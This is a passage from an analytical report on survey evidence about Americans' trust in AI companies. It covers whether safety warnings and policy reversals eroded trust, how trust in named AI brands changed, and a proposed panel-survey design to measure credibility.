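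People's general view of business may also affect how they answer survey questions about AI. The share of Americans who thought businesses had a good effect on people's lives rose from 55% in 2022 to 65% in 2025, so answers to Gallup's question about AI may partly reflect a wider change in mood. By 2026, 80% believed that businesses had raised prices more than they needed to, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026). When pollsters ask about trust in businesses, some people may be thinking about prices rather than AI developers.

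Politics has clearly affected the answers. Gottfried and colleagues report these shares of people with little or no confidence:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

A new president took office between the two surveys, and the companies' leaders grew closer to him. Voters in both parties could see the same reversals, but Democrats lost confidence in the companies while Republicans gained it. A voter's party may influence which reversals look bad. Republicans may have welcomed Altman's retreat from licensing, as Senator Cruz did. In Gallup's data, however, trust in businesses fell most among Republicans between 2025 and 2026, from 41% to 35%.

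People have other complaints that do not depend on whether AI developers contradict themselves. In Laughlin's survey, 39% agreed that people had used AI companies' products to spread misinformation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

### Whether warnings damaged trust

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* (2025) that leading AI companies damaged trust by exaggerating the risks of their technology. He says they did this to make it seem extraordinarily powerful, for instance by comparing it to nuclear weapons. Ng thinks a significant part of the public took them seriously and now believes AI could end the world. He also accuses people in the field of spreading fear to win laws that would hold back competing products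 such as open-source models.

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) argued that if AI is powerful and dangerous, investors may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely, but customers may just be frightened. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters had found that only 26% viewed AI positively.

Extinction does not seem to be most people's main worry, however. In Laughlin's survey, 20% agreed that there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation, about half the share who agreed that the products threatened jobs. Public concern also changed little as the warnings grew stronger. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in late June 2026, three weeks after Anthropic warned that AI might soon design its own successors. The figure had been 50% a year earlier.

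Ng's argument is stronger if it includes warnings about jobs. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a survey of 1,087 adults who recorded spoken answers. The pollsters told them that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and 48% responded with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. But every participant heard the prediction, so nobody can tell how many would have responded the same way without it.

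Losing trust in AI is also different from losing trust in its makers. If people came to fear AI because companies warned them about it, they must have believed the companies. The warnings would then have made AI less popular, but they would have reduced the companies' credibility only among people who concluded, as Ng has, that the danger was hype.

### Questions about sincerity and motives

Laughlin's May survey came closest to asking whether people think AI companies are sincere. Participants saw lists of positive and negative statements about the companies and selected the ones they agreed with.

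| Statement about AI companies | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| They are sincerely interested in limiting their products' harms | 13% |
| They are upfront about limitations and risks | 13% |
| Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |
| The people who run them are not trustworthy | 28% |
| They put profit before the public good | 31% |
| They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks | 33% |
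| They train AI on people's data without clear consent | 32% |

These are poor results for companies that present themselves as candid about danger. But the 87% who did not call the companies sincere did not all call them insincere. At least 60% of participants agreed neither that the leaders were trustworthy nor that they were untrustworthy. Most had apparently not made up their minds or did not feel strongly enough to choose either statement.

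*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports a May poll of 2,064 adults that asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science or make everyday tasks easier. Many people evidently believe the companies have both selfish and unselfish motives.

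A Slingshot Strategies poll provides the only direct sign that members of the public notice the inconsistency. The pollsters quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI was a greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" Most participants did not. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was warning about AI while building it. They were very few of the 1,087 participants, even though the question had shown everyone the warning. People's opinions of Musk's AI company also depended mainly on what they already thought of him.

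In April 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 Americans what they would say to the leaders of the largest AI companies. About 32% discussed the companies' responsibility and motives, including profit. Creativity and intellectual property, which includes the use of artists' work in training, came up least often of the 13 themes YouGov identified. The participants volunteered to talk to an AI and do not represent the public, but their answers make it unlikely that the dispute over copying explains much of the general distrust.

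### Named companies before and after

If inconsistency had a large effect on trust, the companies that changed their positions most should have lost the most trust. Laughlin's comparison of ten AI brands in April 2025 and April 2026 is a rough test of this.

| Brand | Change in net trust (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +6.0 |
| Anthropic | +1.4 |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 |
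| DeepSeek | −1.5 |
| OpenAI | −2.2 |
| Character.AI | −2.5 |
| Meta AI | −5.0 |
| Perplexity | −5.4 |
| xAI | −5.5 |

The order of these losses does not match the companies' records of reversals. OpenAI, which has the longest list of documented reversals, lost less than half as much trust as the AI search company Perplexity. Meta's fall came in the year that it became less committed to open models, but probably few Americans follow its licensing policy. xAI's fall is more likely to have come from its chatbot Grok producing sexualised images of women and children.

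Anthropic's small gain of 1.4 points is particularly hard to interpret. During this period, the company dropped its promise to pause. It also refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it. When Slingshot described that dispute to participants, supporters of both parties praised the company. Anthropic may have gained some trust by keeping to a stated limit despite the blacklisting, and lost some by breaking its promise to pause. The change could also be due to chance.

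### What follows from trusting AI companies

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people who trust AI companies want different policies from people who don't. It used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. It measured trust by combining three questions: whether people trusted the companies, whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety before profit, and whether they thought creators could control their AI.

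Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing AI down. After allowing for age, politics and trust in government and in AI itself, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in trust in companies went with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support for a slowdown. The fall shrank to 0.14 when they also allowed for how dangerous people thought AI was. Perceived danger had a much stronger association, with a rise of one standard deviation going with a rise of 0.49 in support. Once they allowed for perceived danger, trust in companies no longer predicted whether people wanted to ban the most advanced AI.

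If trust affects policy views, a developer that loses the public's trust may face more support for restrictions. But the researchers questioned each person only once, so they cannot show whether distrust or support for restrictions came first. Someone who already wants AI to slow down may distrust the companies for speeding it up.

Just Capital, which studies public expectations of companies, surveyed 1,000 adults online on 18 August 2026 and reported the results in *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*. Of those surveyed, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their own trust in AI models. Among people who used AI every day, 72% said it would increase their trust.

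This result is encouraging for developers that want to slow down, but people often predict their own reactions badly, and the question was about trust in models, not in the companies. It was also about a slowdown that took place. Developers have mostly called for one and carried on, so they cannot assume that the 55% figure applies to them.

### A survey that could settle the matter

Researchers could better measure how reversals affect trust by surveying the same people several times a year about named companies. When one company reversed a position, they could compare the change in its ratings with the change for companies that had not. They would also ask who had heard of the reversal. If one person in ten had, a panel of 5,000 would include about 500 people who knew of it, enough to detect a large loss of trust among them that would not be apparent in the national average.

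People who follow AI news differ from those who don't, so the researchers would also need an experiment within the survey. A random third of the panel could read about the reversal, another third could read equally unwelcome news about the same company that involved no contradiction, such as layoffs, and the rest would read nothing. If the first group lost more trust than the second, the likely cause would be the inconsistency rather than bad news in general.

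The questions would have to measure trust in the company's honesty separately from trust in its competence, its products and AI as a whole. To measure credibility directly, researchers could show everyone the same safety claim, such as that a new model had passed its tests. Half of each group would be told that the claim came from the developer, and half that it came from an independent laboratory. If people who knew about the reversal trusted the developer's claim less than people who didn't, but trusted the laboratory's claim just as much, the reversal would have damaged the developer's credibility. Repeating the questions six months later would show whether the damage lasted.
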